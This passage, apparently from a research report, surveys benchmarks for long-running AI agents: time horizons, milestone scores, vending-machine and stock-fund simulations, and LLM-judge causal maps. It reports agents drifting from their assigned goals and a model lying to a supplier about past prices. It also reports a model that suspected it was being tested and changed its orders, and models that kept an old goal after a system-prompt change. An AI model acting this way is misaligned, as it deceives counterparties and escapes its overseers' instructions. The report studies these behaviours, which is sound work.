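The graph helped in five of the six comparisons and hurt in one. Wang and colleagues do not separate the effects of its parts, and some of the gain may have little to do with remembering requirements. Among the failed software repairs that the researchers could assess, DeepSeek had submitted nothing in 26% with ReAct and 1% with the graph. The graph also used more computation in some settings. For example, GPT-5.6-luna made a median of 29 model calls per software repair with the graph and 15 without it.

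Only STITCH draws on psychology. Yang and colleagues base it on Zacks and Tversky's research on how people divide activity into events, which is related to but separate from work on situation models. They do not cite the event-indexing model, and neither STITCH nor the graph has an index for causes. Wang and colleagues cite no research on how people understand stories, so the graph's resemblance to a situation model seems to be a coincidence, or a sign that similar problems lead to similar designs.

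Both systems give an agent better access to its history, but neither grades a finished trajectory, so better task performance would not validate a coherence score. An agent with an excellent memory could still stray from its assignment, using that memory to find the best mug supplier and sell more gifts. To validate a continuity score, researchers would need trajectories in which they already know whether the agent kept to its assignment, including some with legitimate changes of scene. They would then have to show that the score separates agents that kept to their assignment from those that did not.

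## What do current tests of long-running agents measure?

Most current tests don't supply trajectories of this kind because they score what a run achieved, not whether the agent kept to its assignment. Tests of goal drift come closest, and one recent benchmark checks whether a language model can keep to the plot of a film.

### Final success

The simplest tests give an agent a task and record whether the result passes a check. The tasks can be hard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

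Pass-or-fail scores become less informative as tasks get longer. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time, another 99.5%, and any mistake ruins the run. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 90% and 95% of the time. On a 2,000-step task, both almost always fail, so an evaluator can no longer tell from their scores which is better. This example overstates the problem because real agents can correct mistakes. But *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found the same problem throughout the field, and that researchers are responding by measuring individual steps.

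METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, converts passes and fails into a length of time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. Each model attempts each task about eight times, people do the same tasks against the clock, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

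P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task.

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also "getting harder to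 measure". To judge how far Claude Mythos 5.2 had advanced on tasks with checkable results, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from the model's developer.

Two reanalyses suggest treating individual time horizons with caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 models that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor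 of 2.3.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent can stay on an assignment. The agent might finish such a task in 20 minutes. It might also spend most of the run on something unrelated, return to the task, and get the same score as an agent that stayed on it throughout.

### Partial progress

Milestones give an evaluator more information. AgentBoard, a 2024 benchmark by Chang Ma and colleagues, divides tasks into subgoals and reports a progress rate, one of the measures listed in *AutoVend*. The progress rate at any step is the highest share of subgoals the agent has met at once so far. An agent that meets three of four subgoals and then undoes one still has a progress rate of 75%. If filling the shelves with food had been one of the grocery's milestones, the agent would have earned credit in March and kept that credit after it stopped ordering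 food in October.

Google's Android Bench 2.0, a set of 30 app-development tasks, uses a similar measure. *Android Bench 2.0 focuses on long-horizon tasks, agent evaluations* (Li, 2026) reported its release in September. Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives a pass rate and a completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution, even if it failed. The table combines a result from November with one Google published in September.

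| Model | Pass rate | Completion rate | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (November) | 40.0% | 80.9% | $1,575 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 28.0% | 82.2% | $376 |

Sonnet passed more tasks, but Astra came slightly closer to finishing on average. If a passed task counts as 100% complete, Sonnet's failed attempts were about 68% complete and Astra's about 75%. With only 30 tasks, the confidence intervals for the pass rates overlap widely (24% to 56% for Sonnet and 13% to 42% for Astra), so their order on pass rate could easily reverse.

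Unlike a pass rate, the completion rate distinguishes a run that nearly succeeded from one that achieved nothing. It still measures only what the agent achieved, not how it got there. Milestones also cover only what the designers thought to list, and few people designing a test about running a grocery would think to check that the store does not turn into a gift shop.

### Running a business

A business has no natural finishing point, so tests of this kind score agents by money. The first version of *Vending-Bench* added up the agent's cash, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. The model's worst run ended with $476, less than the $500 it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

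This total does not reflect some problems recorded in the logs. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet often ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of restocking from its own storage, and the accumulating stock counted toward its score. In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded too early that deliveries had arrived and could not stock the machine. It decided to close the business, could not explain why the $2 daily fee was still being charged, and tried to contact the FBI. Nearly every step follows from the mistake about the deliveries, so a causal map of this run would be well connected even though the agent had stopped selling anything.

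Such failures did not seem to come from running out of memory, because they showed no clear correlation with when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up.

Vending-Bench 2 no longer counts unsold stock in an agent's score. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score in September 2026, at $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. It also notes that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. Steady activity is a useful sign that an agent has not stalled, but it doesn't distinguish these models from the grocery's agent, which was also busy all year.

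When Andon Labs checked the models' messages for misconduct, it counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged those lower prices. The rule connects a message to information the model had earlier, which no calculation based on the balance could do.

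A balance may also reflect what a model believes about the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model suspected it was in a test and recalled details of how the *Vending-Bench* paper simulates customers. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and it ordered too little to get wholesale prices. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the small orders, but an evaluator who saw only the score wouldn't know the model had been suspicious.

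Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests agents by having them run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, though it made no sales. Another model's business selling same-day funeral programs made two sales but lost $503. A profit score over 77 hours can therefore rank an agent that does little above one that finds customers.

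### Goal drift in a stock market

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures goal drift by putting an agent in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions give it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represents a quarter of a year, in which the agent sees new prices and buys or sells stocks. One group of stocks suits the assigned goal and the other suits a competing goal, such as profit, so the researchers can score every trade automatically.

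They tried to make the agent drift in two ways. In the pressure setting, it received e-mails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rivals' success, but never a direct order to change its goal. In the goal-switching setting, they instructed it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then turn to emissions. The agent had to notice for itself when to switch. A third setting combined the two.

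Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had neither pressure nor a temporary goal, and computed two scores:

Drift through action = aligned share of the investment budget in the baseline − aligned share in the test run

Drift through inaction = misaligned share of final holdings in the test run − misaligned share in the baseline

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test run, its drift through action is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. Negative results count as zero. The second score applies only after a goal switch, when the agent should sell what it bought for the temporary goal.

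All four models drifted under pressure when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case. Which models drifted most also depended on the setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score above 0.9 under pressure when the instructions only stated a profit goal. After a goal switch, with the stronger instructions, it never drifted through action in 240 runs, some of which included 64 steps on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 such steps.

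Agents drifted more through inaction than through action. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks after a switch, but it increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the temporary phase got longer.

To look for causes, the researchers then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions explained little. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random text, drift rose with the number of such messages. They inferred that models imitate the pattern of their previous behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copied the random text would also get the maximum drift score, even though it would have broken down rather than pursued another goal.

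If imitation is the cause, each gift order in the log would have made it harder for the grocery's agent to return to food. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because it was already too easy for Sonnet.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave the same simulation to newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a simpler score:

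GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

Suppose a fund has $10 million, with $7 million in stocks that suit its goal and $3 million in stocks that don't. Then

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.3

The score runs from 0, for no drift, to 1. When all the money is in stocks, it equals the misaligned share. Money in neither group counts as half misaligned, so an agent that buys nothing scores 0.5. The score describes the fund at one moment, so an agent can stray, correct itself and return to 0. But the 2025 score for action adds up the whole evaluation period, so early mistakes remain in it.

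Under pressure alone, every newer model stayed at zero drift for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, did drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after a 30-step run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its behaviour and generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might have misled different models.

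In the 2025 study, asking an agent for its goal at the end of a run gave a good indication of how far it had drifted. The newer models' answers may be less informative, since several could state the goal but still failed to follow it.

Goal switches were harder. GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps, then failed to switch to profit. Ten steps later, newer models took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently brought drift down to zero within ten steps. Many of the others invested each new quarterly budget in profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks bought earlier.

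Suppose a model takes over a fund with $50 million in the wrong stocks. It receives $5 million in each of ten quarters and invests all of it in the right ones. The fund then holds $50 million of each kind, and GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (50 − 50) / 100 = 0.5, although every purchase served the goal. The share of actions without a goal, one of the scores based on research into characters' goals, would be zero. A causal network would not show the problem either, because its nodes are events and the sale never happened. But a coder who listed "sell the old holdings" as a subgoal would find it still open at the end, like the grocery's fridge repair.

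Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did not recover fully until Menon and colleagues stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. They had used this clearer wording in the takeover experiments, and some of the same models had recovered completely in other settings, so they classed the unsold stocks as drift.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the agent's goal after 15 steps by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Their runs would score higher on continuity between neighbouring steps than runs by models that obeyed the new instructions. General obedience to the system prompt also did not predict resistance to drift. When a user's message contradicted the prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt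 more often than any model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the models that inherited drift most readily.

Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent orders a queue of emergency patients. It is told to put insured patients first, but pressures such as patients' deaths push it to treat the sickest first. The drift score (GD) is the share of pairs, each with one insured and one uninsured patient, that are in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is first in the queue and the other is last, two pairs are in the wrong order and GD is 0.5. Most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift more easily here than in the stock market simulation. GD measures consistency with the assigned goal rather than good conduct, so an agent that makes a dying patient wait because they are uninsured can get a perfect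 score.

Both simulations depend on choices that the researchers labelled in advance. One could apply the formula to the grocery by labelling food as aligned and gifts as misaligned. If the agent spent $600 on food and $1,400 on gifts in September, GD would be 0.5 − 0.5 × (600 − 1,400) / 2,000, or 0.7. But in January nobody would have known to label mugs. The same labels would also count the first box of mugs in July as drift, even though it was a sensible way to fill an empty shelf.

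Newer studies use more varied tasks. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* measures how agents come to violate explicit constraints during realistic programming work. *Sell Me This Stock* gave agents manipulated risk figures while they provided investment advice. The agents' recommendations no longer matched the user's risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns, but quality scores for the advice hardly changed. Manipulating only the current turn still produced 95% of the violations, so most of the problem did not build up over time, although the paper's subtitle refers to "recommendation drift". An evaluator who finds that an agent has departed from its assignment therefore needs to check when that began before calling it drift.

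### Facts and commitments

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can keep a story consistent while another model interferes with it. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, has 100 environments built from film synopses. One model narrates, and the other plays a character who tries to disrupt the plot, for instance by accusing a suspect too early or rushing to a later scene.

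Each environment has three parts. A ledger records the facts, such as where a character is, and is updated as the story develops. A fixed list of commitments sets out what must stay true, which events must happen before others, and what the player must eventually achieve. An ordered list of plot steps measures progress. After every turn, a language-model judge checks whether the narrator has contradicted a fact, broken a commitment or ignored the player's action. If a second check confirms the problem, the run ends. Otherwise it continues, up to a limit of 100 turns.

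GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, with 42% of its runs still free of violations after 20 turns. Contradicted facts were the most common problem, occurring in 40% to 68% of runs depending on the model. All six models are older than the current leaders, so newer ones may do better.

Lasting more turns did not mean covering more of the plot. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average and covered 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 and covered 15%. A narrator can avoid contradictions by letting little happen, much as an agent can avoid losing money by selling nothing.

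With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's runs lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, but most still ended in a violation, so the interference was only part of the difficulty. Adding a structured memory system called HiAgent cut the share of GPT-4o-mini's runs with broken commitments from 26% to 4%, but raised the share in which the narrator ignored the player from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the memory summarized the player's actions too coarsely. It seems to have improved recall of distant commitments but weakened local coherence.

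The choice of judge affected the rate of broken commitments more than the rate of contradicted facts. Three judges found contradicted facts in 60%, 64% and 67% of GPT-4o-mini's runs, and broken commitments in 26%, 32% and 41%. Human experts reviewed 100 results and disputed four. Since nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's runs ended in a violation, this review mostly tested for false alarms and provides much less evidence about violations that the judge missed.

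For the grocery, the commitment could be to keep everyday food on the shelves all year. The October decision would break it, but the milk that spoiled in July would break it first and end the run. The method would catch the drift only if the rule allowed for short gaps in supply. Because a violation ends the run, the method also could not show whether the agent recovered from one. It checks for contradictions more than for connections, so a narrator could avoid a violation with a series of unrelated scenes, as long as they were compatible and took account of the player.

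### How the tests compare with story methods

These tests differ from the story methods partly in what researchers mean by coherence. Chen and colleagues define it as consistency with "a single evolving representation of the goal" and the plan for reaching it. This is closer to goal consistency than to causal coherence. Because the definition allows the representation to evolve, it is unclear whether the grocery's October note, which openly announces a new goal, would count as coherent.

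None of the current tests in the table below maps how one step led to another. Other work comes close to doing this, including the Causal Collaboration Effectiveness metric and benchmarks for identifying which step caused a failure. The entries for the story methods are based on how coders apply those methods and on the grocery example. The pair counts are based on an assumed log length of 3,000 events.

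| Method | Unit scored | Known goal needed? | Sensitive to links between steps? | Sensitive to drift? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success and time horizon | End result of a run | Yes, as a check on the result | No | Only if drift spoils the result | About eight runs per task, plus timed human attempts |
| Partial progress | Milestones or share of the solution | Yes, usually in parts | Little | Only if it leaves a milestone unmet | $376 and $1,575 per full run in the two Android Bench examples |
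| Business result | Closing balance or profit | Yes, profit | No | Only if drift costs money | $104 to $810 per run for three recent models on Vending-Bench 2 |
| Goal-drift score | Investments or queue order at each step | Yes, with every option labelled | No | Yes, toward the labelled alternative | A purpose-built simulation, then automatic scoring |
| NCP-Bench | Each turn of a story | Yes, as facts and commitments | Partly, through rules about order | Yes, if a commitment covers it | Several judge calls per turn |
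| Causal network | Pairs of events | No, but the coder must choose an outcome | Yes | No | About 4.5 million pairs if coders test all of them |
| Goal structure | Actions and subgoals | Yes | Partly, from actions to the goals they serve | Yes, if coders use the original instructions | A judgment about every action and subgoal |
| Situation model | Neighbouring events on five dimensions | No | Partly, as one dimension of five | Poorly, because harmless changes of scene also lower the score | About 15,000 yes-or-no judgments |

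## Can a language model draw the causal map of a trajectory?

A trajectory with 1,000 steps contains 499,500 pairs of an earlier and a later step. A human coder who spent ten seconds on each pair would need about eight months of full-time work to map the trajectory. A language-model judge could do the job much faster, but the usefulness of its map depends on how closely it matches the one a careful person would draw.

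A limited literature search found no study that applied the psychologists' coding scheme to an agent's trajectory. The search was too small to rule one out, and it did not specifically target comparisons between models' causal maps and those of trained human coders. The closest metric it found is Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), which *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced to measure how much of a team's work contributed to its success.

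### Tracing back from success

AgentWorld is a benchmark set in an online role-playing game. Teams of 3 to 20 agents get tasks such as forging swords or defeating monsters. In each round, every agent either takes one game action or sends one chat message. The agents cannot see each other's observations or reasoning, so they have to coordinate by chat. At the end, a program checks whether the team succeeded.

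In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have 25 rounds to make a magic staff. A log yields four sticks, and a staff takes five sticks and a bead, which the wizard already has. To score a run, the judge works backward:

1. It picks out the actions that directly achieved the objective. Here, that is crafting the staff.
2. It goes back one round at a time. In each round, it decides which actions enabled any of the later actions already on its list.
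3. It adds those actions to the list, so that it can look for whatever enabled them in turn.

The score is then

CCE = contributing actions / all actions

In Shu and colleagues' example run, the team took 27 actions. The lumberjack's log deliveries count as contributing because they made later crafting possible. The judge marked 12 actions as contributing, so CCE is 12/27, or 44.4%.

This is close to the share of story events on the causal chain, and the other 15 actions are like dead ends. Shu and colleagues describe the judge's result as a graph, but it isn't a full causal network because it lists only which actions in a round contributed, not what each one led to. An evaluator therefore can't use it to compute links per event or causal distance, the scores that best predicted what readers found important and how fast they retrieved it.

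### Success and efficiency

A failed run gets a CCE of zero, so a model's overall score is its success rate multiplied by its average score on successful runs. For Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best overall score, that is 0.52 × 0.609 = 0.317, slightly below the 0.320 that Shu and colleagues report. They give the average score on successful runs for three of the models below. The values for DeepSeek and Muse-Glimmer are the overall score divided by the success rate.

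| Model | Success rate | Overall CCE | CCE on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 38% | 0.128 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 |

In the 20 tasks that DeepSeek completed, about 63% of its actions contributed to success, a slightly higher share than Gemini's. Its overall share is low mainly because it failed the other 80 tasks. Shu and colleagues' conclusion that DeepSeek wastes nearly 88% of its actions is therefore misleading, as is their conclusion that less than a third of agents' actions contribute to success even for the best model.

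The score on successes is more informative. GPT-5 Mini and Muse-Glimmer completed similar numbers of tasks, but the judge found a use for 57% of GPT-5 Mini's actions in those runs and only 34% of Muse-Glimmer's. Success rates alone would not show this difference. However, each model succeeded on a different set of tasks, and a model that completes only easy ones may look efficient because they leave little room for wasted effort.

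It is also unclear what counts as a high score. Agents that chose actions at random completed 5.7% of the tasks. The CCE of those runs would be a useful baseline, but Shu and colleagues do not list it. If the judge found that 40% of random actions contributed to a success, Gemini's 61% would be much less impressive.

### How CCE differs from a story's causal chain

The table compares CCE with the procedure that Trabasso and his colleagues developed for stories.

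| | Story events on the causal chain | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| What the map includes | Events and states, including things that happen to the characters | Agents' actions and chat messages |
| Test for a link | Would the later event have happened without the earlier one? | Did the earlier action enable a later one? |
| Marginal help | Not enough | Enough |
| Failed attempts | On the chain if the failure prompted an attempt that worked | No explicit rule |
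| Runs that end in failure | The chain can lead to the failure | Score of zero |
| Several characters or agents | One network with everyone's actions | One list, plus a separate score for each agent |

Under Shu and colleagues' formal definition, an earlier action must have been necessary for the later one. But they give the judge looser instructions. They ask whether an action enabled any of the contributing actions, and tell the judge to "be inclusive" and count anything even somewhat helpful.

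Sometimes the looser test gives a better answer. Suppose the lumberjack brings logs to both teammates, and either delivery would have been enough to make the staff. Neither delivery passes the necessity test, because the team would still have made the staff without it, but the looser test counts both. However, the looser test may also count a message like "let me know if you need any help", which Shu and colleagues class as idle chatter in their analysis of communication errors.

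They accept some false positives because they believe each one inflates the score by only a single action, but their own procedure makes this unlikely. The judge traces back from every action it marks, so one mistake can bring in all the steps that led to it. If a judge decided that the grocery's logo had helped the holiday sales a little, it would go on to mark the whole week of design work. Similarly, if the judge overlooks the only link between two parts of a run, everything before that link drops out of the score.

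Failed attempts are harder to map. The CCE judge's instructions list four ways a step can contribute: producing a resource, moving to a needed location, sharing information and completing a prerequisite. A failure that prompts a better plan is not on the list, so the judge might leave out a step like the cat's refusal in the farmer's story.

The judge also sees only a list of actions, without the events around them. In the grocery, the fridge breakdown connects the milk to the mugs. A judge that didn't know about the breakdown would see a grocery contract in February and a mug order in July, with no apparent connection. If gift sales count as success, it might mark only the two mug orders and the change of priority, three of the agent's seven actions (43%). If it knew about the fridge and counted the failed order, it would mark six (86%). Anyone who applies CCE to a single agent should therefore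 show the judge what the agent observed as well as what it did.

CCE scores failed runs zero, so it cannot show how a failure came about. The vending-machine run that ended with an attempt to contact the FBI would have a well-connected story map, but CCE would give it the same zero as a run of random actions.

Shu and colleagues add a useful score for each agent, which divides its contributing actions by all its actions. Story researchers have no standard equivalent for characters. Suppose two agents take ten actions each. If five of each agent's actions contribute, CCE is 0.5. If nine of one agent's actions and one of the other's contribute, CCE is still 0.5, but the individual scores of 0.9 and 0.1 show that one agent did nearly all the useful work.

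### How reliable is the judge?

Shu and colleagues checked the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by having one person label 84 actions from 11 tasks as contributing or not, following the same instructions as the model. The person and the model agreed on 69 of them, or 82%, which gives a kappa of 0.64. This is similar to the 0.62 estimated for the two people who judged whether neighbouring story sentences were causally related. With only 84 labels, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.48 and 0.80, and the range would be wider if the judge tends to get several labels wrong in the same task. Because only one person labelled the actions, the test also doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

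Shu and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. It agreed with GPT-4.1 at a kappa of 0.66 over 7,298 decisions. They take this as evidence that the question is well defined, since the human agreed with GPT-4.1 about as well as Claude did. This is some evidence, but two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Both checks measure only whether an action contributed. A judge could mark the right actions for the wrong reasons, for example by assuming that every delivery of materials is useful. It would then do well on this test but would not reliably identify how one step led to another.

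The strongest-sounding result is that the ranking of the four main models stayed the same under three judges, the third being Llama-4 Maverick. But the judge has no influence on the success rate, which ranges from 20% to 52% and largely determines the overall score. Dividing each overall score by the success rate removes that influence:

| CCE on successes | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: Llama-4 Maverick |
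|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The ranking now depends on the judge. Claude Haiku comes first with GPT-4.1 as the judge and third with Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek comes last with Claude Sonnet 4 and first with Llama-4 Maverick, though its scores come from only 20 successful runs. Claude Haiku's lead on successes may therefore depend as much on GPT-4.1's judgments as on Claude Haiku's trajectories. Only the part of CCE that a program measures without any causal judgment is stable.

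### Asking for a coherence rating instead

An evaluator could ask a model to rate a trajectory's coherence without drawing the map. Shu and colleagues avoided such ratings because they are subjective and vary with the judge model. Research on stories suggests that the ratings may also miss obvious contradictions.

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from a psychology experiment. The stories in each pair are nearly identical, but a late event contradicts something earlier in only one of them. One pair uses the story of Mary and her cheeseburger.

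The models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B separated the two versions best, averaging 6.47 for the consistent stories and 4.61 for the contradictory ones, which is still above the neutral point of 4. Qwen2.5 7B barely separated them, averaging 6.63 for the consistent stories and 6.61 for the contradictory ones. Asking for a true-or-false answer on whether the story was coherent didn't help. Using models that reason before answering didn't help either, and these models sometimes reported problems that weren't there. One flagged as odd that a character who goes for walks also exercises before and after them.

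The models' internal states held more information than their answers did. De Langis and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's activations to distinguish the two versions of the story. Depending on the model, the probe was right 80% to 96% of the time just after the contradictory sentence, but only 60% to 82% of the time at the end of the story. A judge that reads a whole log before answering might lose track of a contradiction in the same way, which is a reason to question it at each step.

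But the probes may have detected surprise rather than contradiction. In another version, the story explains that Mary's friend had overheard people talking about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is still unexpected, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes distinguished this version from the contradictory one with only 41% to 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A judge with the same weakness would not be able to tell whether the grocery's agent had abandoned its instructions or the owner had changed them.

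de Langis and colleagues also report that models are more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than to behaviour that clashes with a character's traits. Human reading times showed no such difference. This would matter for agents, because an owner's instructions resemble a character trait. Nothing about grocery stores in general rules out selling mugs, so a judge can spot the problem only by remembering what this owner asked for.

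The evidence for this difference is mixed. Some of it is based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. In the original 18 story pairs, as listed in the 2025 preprint by de Langis and colleagues, a contradiction raised perplexity for Llama 3.1 70B from 16.0 to 31.3 in the setting stories and from 6.3 to 11.7 in the trait stories. The first increase is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity roughly doubled in both cases. For two of the six models, it grew by a larger factor in the trait stories. The probes generally did better on setting conflicts, so the difference may be real, but it is probably smaller than the perplexity gap suggests.

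All six models are small or old by current standards, and the newest judges may detect contradictions like Mary's cheeseburger without difficulty. An evaluator can easily test this by inserting a few known contradictions into real logs and counting how many the judge detects.

### One link at a time or the whole map?

How an evaluator asks about causes can matter as much as the choice of model. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) turned known causal graphs into short texts and asked models about the causes in two ways. In one, the model answered whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. In the other, the model wrote out the causal graph of the entire text, and a program read the answer off the graph.

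Some of the texts came from a database of causal claims collected from the web. The texts sometimes conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, as when stream bank erosion eventually led to higher prices. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for texts made from real sentences.

| Does the text fit the model's general knowledge? | Direct question | Direct question with step-by-step reasoning | Graph of the whole text |
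|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| No | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

When the text conflicted with general knowledge, the model's answers to direct questions were little better than guesses. It seems to have relied on general knowledge instead of the text. A model that judges trajectories this way might attribute higher sales to the grocery's logo because logos usually help a business, even though the agent never used this one.

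GPT-4o also made errors when a text described effects before their causes, often assuming that whatever came first was the cause. These errors became more frequent as the texts grew longer, up to 20 events. Having the model extract the whole graph largely solved this problem too, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the graph back to the model with the text and asked again. An evaluator who has a model draw a map should therefore use a program to compute the scores from it, rather than asking the model to interpret it.

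Agent logs run forward in time, so a judge is unlikely to reverse cause and effect. But the same reliance on order could lead it to link steps merely because one followed the other. Most of Yamin and colleagues' texts can't reveal that mistake, because the events in them form a single chain in which each event leads to all the later ones. A model could answer every question about these texts correctly by putting the events in order and assuming that earlier events always cause later ones.

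Logs have branches and dead ends. Yamin and colleagues also tested texts in which one event had several effects or several events shared an effect. Models did somewhat worse on these, and extracting the graph gave no clear advantage. The high scores in the table are therefore stronger evidence that models can map simple stories than that they can map trajectories.

In the study, three graduate students reconstructed the causal order from 150 of the texts with more than 98% accuracy. This is much easier than coding a log, because the texts state their causal links outright, with phrases such as "led to". The study also tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A current model may no longer score 52%, but the experiment is a good template for testing one.

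### What a map costs

Asking about every pair of steps separately takes a lot of compute, even with a model. A 1,000-step trajectory has 499,500 pairs, so at 200 tokens per question, the total is about 100 million tokens.

AgentWorld's judge handles a whole round at once, so it needs far fewer questions. A team of 20 agents takes 1,000 actions in 50 rounds, which requires 50 questions plus one to find the successful actions. For a single agent, each step is its own round, so 1,000 actions require 1,000 questions.

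The questions also get longer as the judge works backward, because each includes all the contributing actions found so far. If 60% of a single agent's actions contribute, spread evenly over the run, and each takes 20 tokens to describe, the list averages 300 actions, or 6,000 tokens. The whole sweep then takes about 6 million tokens, far fewer than 100 million. But the judge still has to assess about 300,000 pairs, 60% of the total, with hundreds of actions in front of it at a time.

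Shu and colleagues suggest other shortcuts, such as comparing only actions that involve the same resource, place or chat channel, or only actions within a limited time of each other. In the grocery, a two-month limit would keep the link from the first box of mugs to the bigger order, but would rule out any direct link between the January instructions and the October change of priority. An evaluator who wants to catch goal drift should at least compare every step with the instructions, which adds only 1,000 pairs.

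### Maps taken from code

A program can find some links without a judge. For example, it can connect a purchase to a delivery record with the same order number. The agent's software also limits which steps can affect each other, since a tool can use only the data it receives.

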